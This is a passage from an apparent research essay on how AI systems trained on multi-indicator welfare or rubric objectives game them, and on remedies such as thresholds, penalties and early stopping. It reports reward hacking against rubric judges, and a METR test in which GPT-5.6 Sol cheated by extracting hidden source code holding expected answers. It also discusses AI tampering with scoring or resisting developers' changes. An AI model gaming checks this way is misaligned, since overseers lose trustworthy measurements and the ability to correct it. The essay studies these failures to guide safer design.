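The effect of a weighted sum also depended on the subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why it rose. A weighted sum is evidently not always harmful, so a designer would have to test it in each area where the system works.

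Another approach is Rubric Dropout, which *RubricArmor* (2026) describes. It removes some criteria at random at every step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This may help if a model is exploiting a particular combination of criteria, but it wouldn't help in the effort example. Removing one of the three indicators at random would leave an average score of 18 for faking and 6 for honest work, so faking would still score three times as high. *RubricArmor*'s own method instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

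### Objectives that stop at enough

If raising an indicator above a threshold adds nothing to the score, a system has less reason to fake it. In the effort example, thresholds reduce the effort spent on faking from 9 units to 1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't apply to them, because it assumes that more of a rewarded attribute always raises the score. Bhutan's index shows that such thresholds can describe how people live, but Bhutan's ministries don't optimise it very hard.

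A designer who raises the thresholds slightly, hoping to get more of everything, can lose one of the real goods entirely. At 3.8, the system can meet all three thresholds with its 9 units of effort by faking the third indicator. At 4, meeting all three would take 9.3 units, so it can meet only two. The pair that takes the least effort is the faked indicator and one of the real goods, so the other real good gets nothing and 3.7 units go unused.

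Direct evidence on objectives with modest targets is thin. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies simple tasks in which a system repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The system satisfices, meaning it looks for an option whose average payoff exceeds a set level instead of trying to maximize its total payoff. The paper treats the midpoint between the best and second-best options as the optimal level. If three options pay off 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the time, that level is 70 per cent and only the best option passes. The tasks can therefore test how well a system finds the best option, but they provide little evidence on whether a system with a modest target is less likely to cheat.

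*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) applies a related idea to language models with several rewards. Its method shifts weight during training from objectives the model has already mastered to the others. The experiments cover mathematics and coding, where a computer can often check the answers. With welfare indicators, the method could treat a faked indicator as mastered. That would reduce the pressure to fake it further, but it would also stop the designer from getting any more of the welfare that the indicator is meant to measure.

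A designer can also limit how hard the system optimises, whatever the objective. Coste and colleagues found that a small penalty for moving away from the original model worked when combined with a cautious ensemble. The penalty was less useful in the medical experiments, because making it strong enough to restore appropriateness also stopped the model from learning much. The designer could also stop training early. The model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge peaked at step 200 on an independent medical benchmark, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a decline that did not show in its training reward.

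Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with access to the rubric, and the researchers calculate how probable those answers would be without it. While training is working, the model's behavior with and without the rubric becomes more alike. When it stops converging, the real improvement has probably stopped too. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's scores. But it can't detect qualities that the rubric omits, because it only measures how far the model has absorbed the rubric.

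### Governments and AI optimisers

All these experiments concern written answers, and nobody has shown that an AI system given welfare indicators would exploit them in the same way. The policy record does cover welfare indicators, but it involves much weaker optimisers than an AI system. Its relevance to AI design depends on how the two kinds of optimiser differ.

The most obvious difference is speed. UNDP publishes the HDI about once a year, and Bhutan has surveyed its people three times since 2010. In the medical experiments with a weighted sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 training steps, or about 25,600 scored answers at the study's usual settings. An annual review would have come far too late to revise the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, by contrast, requires a system that changes things slowly compared with how fast people react.

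AI systems can also search much more widely than officials can. When World Bank officials wanted a better rank for China, they considered a handful of options over several days. Coste and colleagues' system compared up to 12,500 answers to a single prompt. A ministry may never use a strange combination of changes that raises an index while making people worse off, because nobody there would think of it. Adding indicators makes such combinations rarer, but a wide enough search can still find them.

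Governments often compile the figures that others judge them by, but they need other people's help to falsify those figures. A language model in training can make an answer look better than it is without anyone's help, because it writes everything its judge reads. A system that acts on computers may also be able to tamper with the scoring process itself.

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The result of the test is a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating:

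| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what the model can do, and it notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts may affect how often a model cheats. Still, the largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. Combining results from a whole suite of tasks didn't protect the measure, because the model could cheat on several of them, including long ones that strongly affect the estimate. A welfare objective with many indicators could fail in the same way if the AI system had access to the computers holding the data.

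Governments can change the measure itself, which an AI system shouldn't be able to do. New Zealand's parliament repealed the country's wellbeing duties after six years, on a proposal from the government that had found them inconvenient. An AI system's developer normally sets the objective and can change it or stop the training without the system's approval. This should make an AI objective easier to correct than a law, as long as the system can't interfere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy includes the same condition.

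Developers can also run experiments that governments can't. They can train the same model under six aggregation rules and compare the results, or check what a reward would score highly before training anything, as the medical researchers did with their edited answers. Testing a reward on written answers takes minutes, but learning whether a system has improved people's health or friendships may take years. Developers would have to wait for surveys to measure those effects, and the system could have changed a lot by the time the results arrived.
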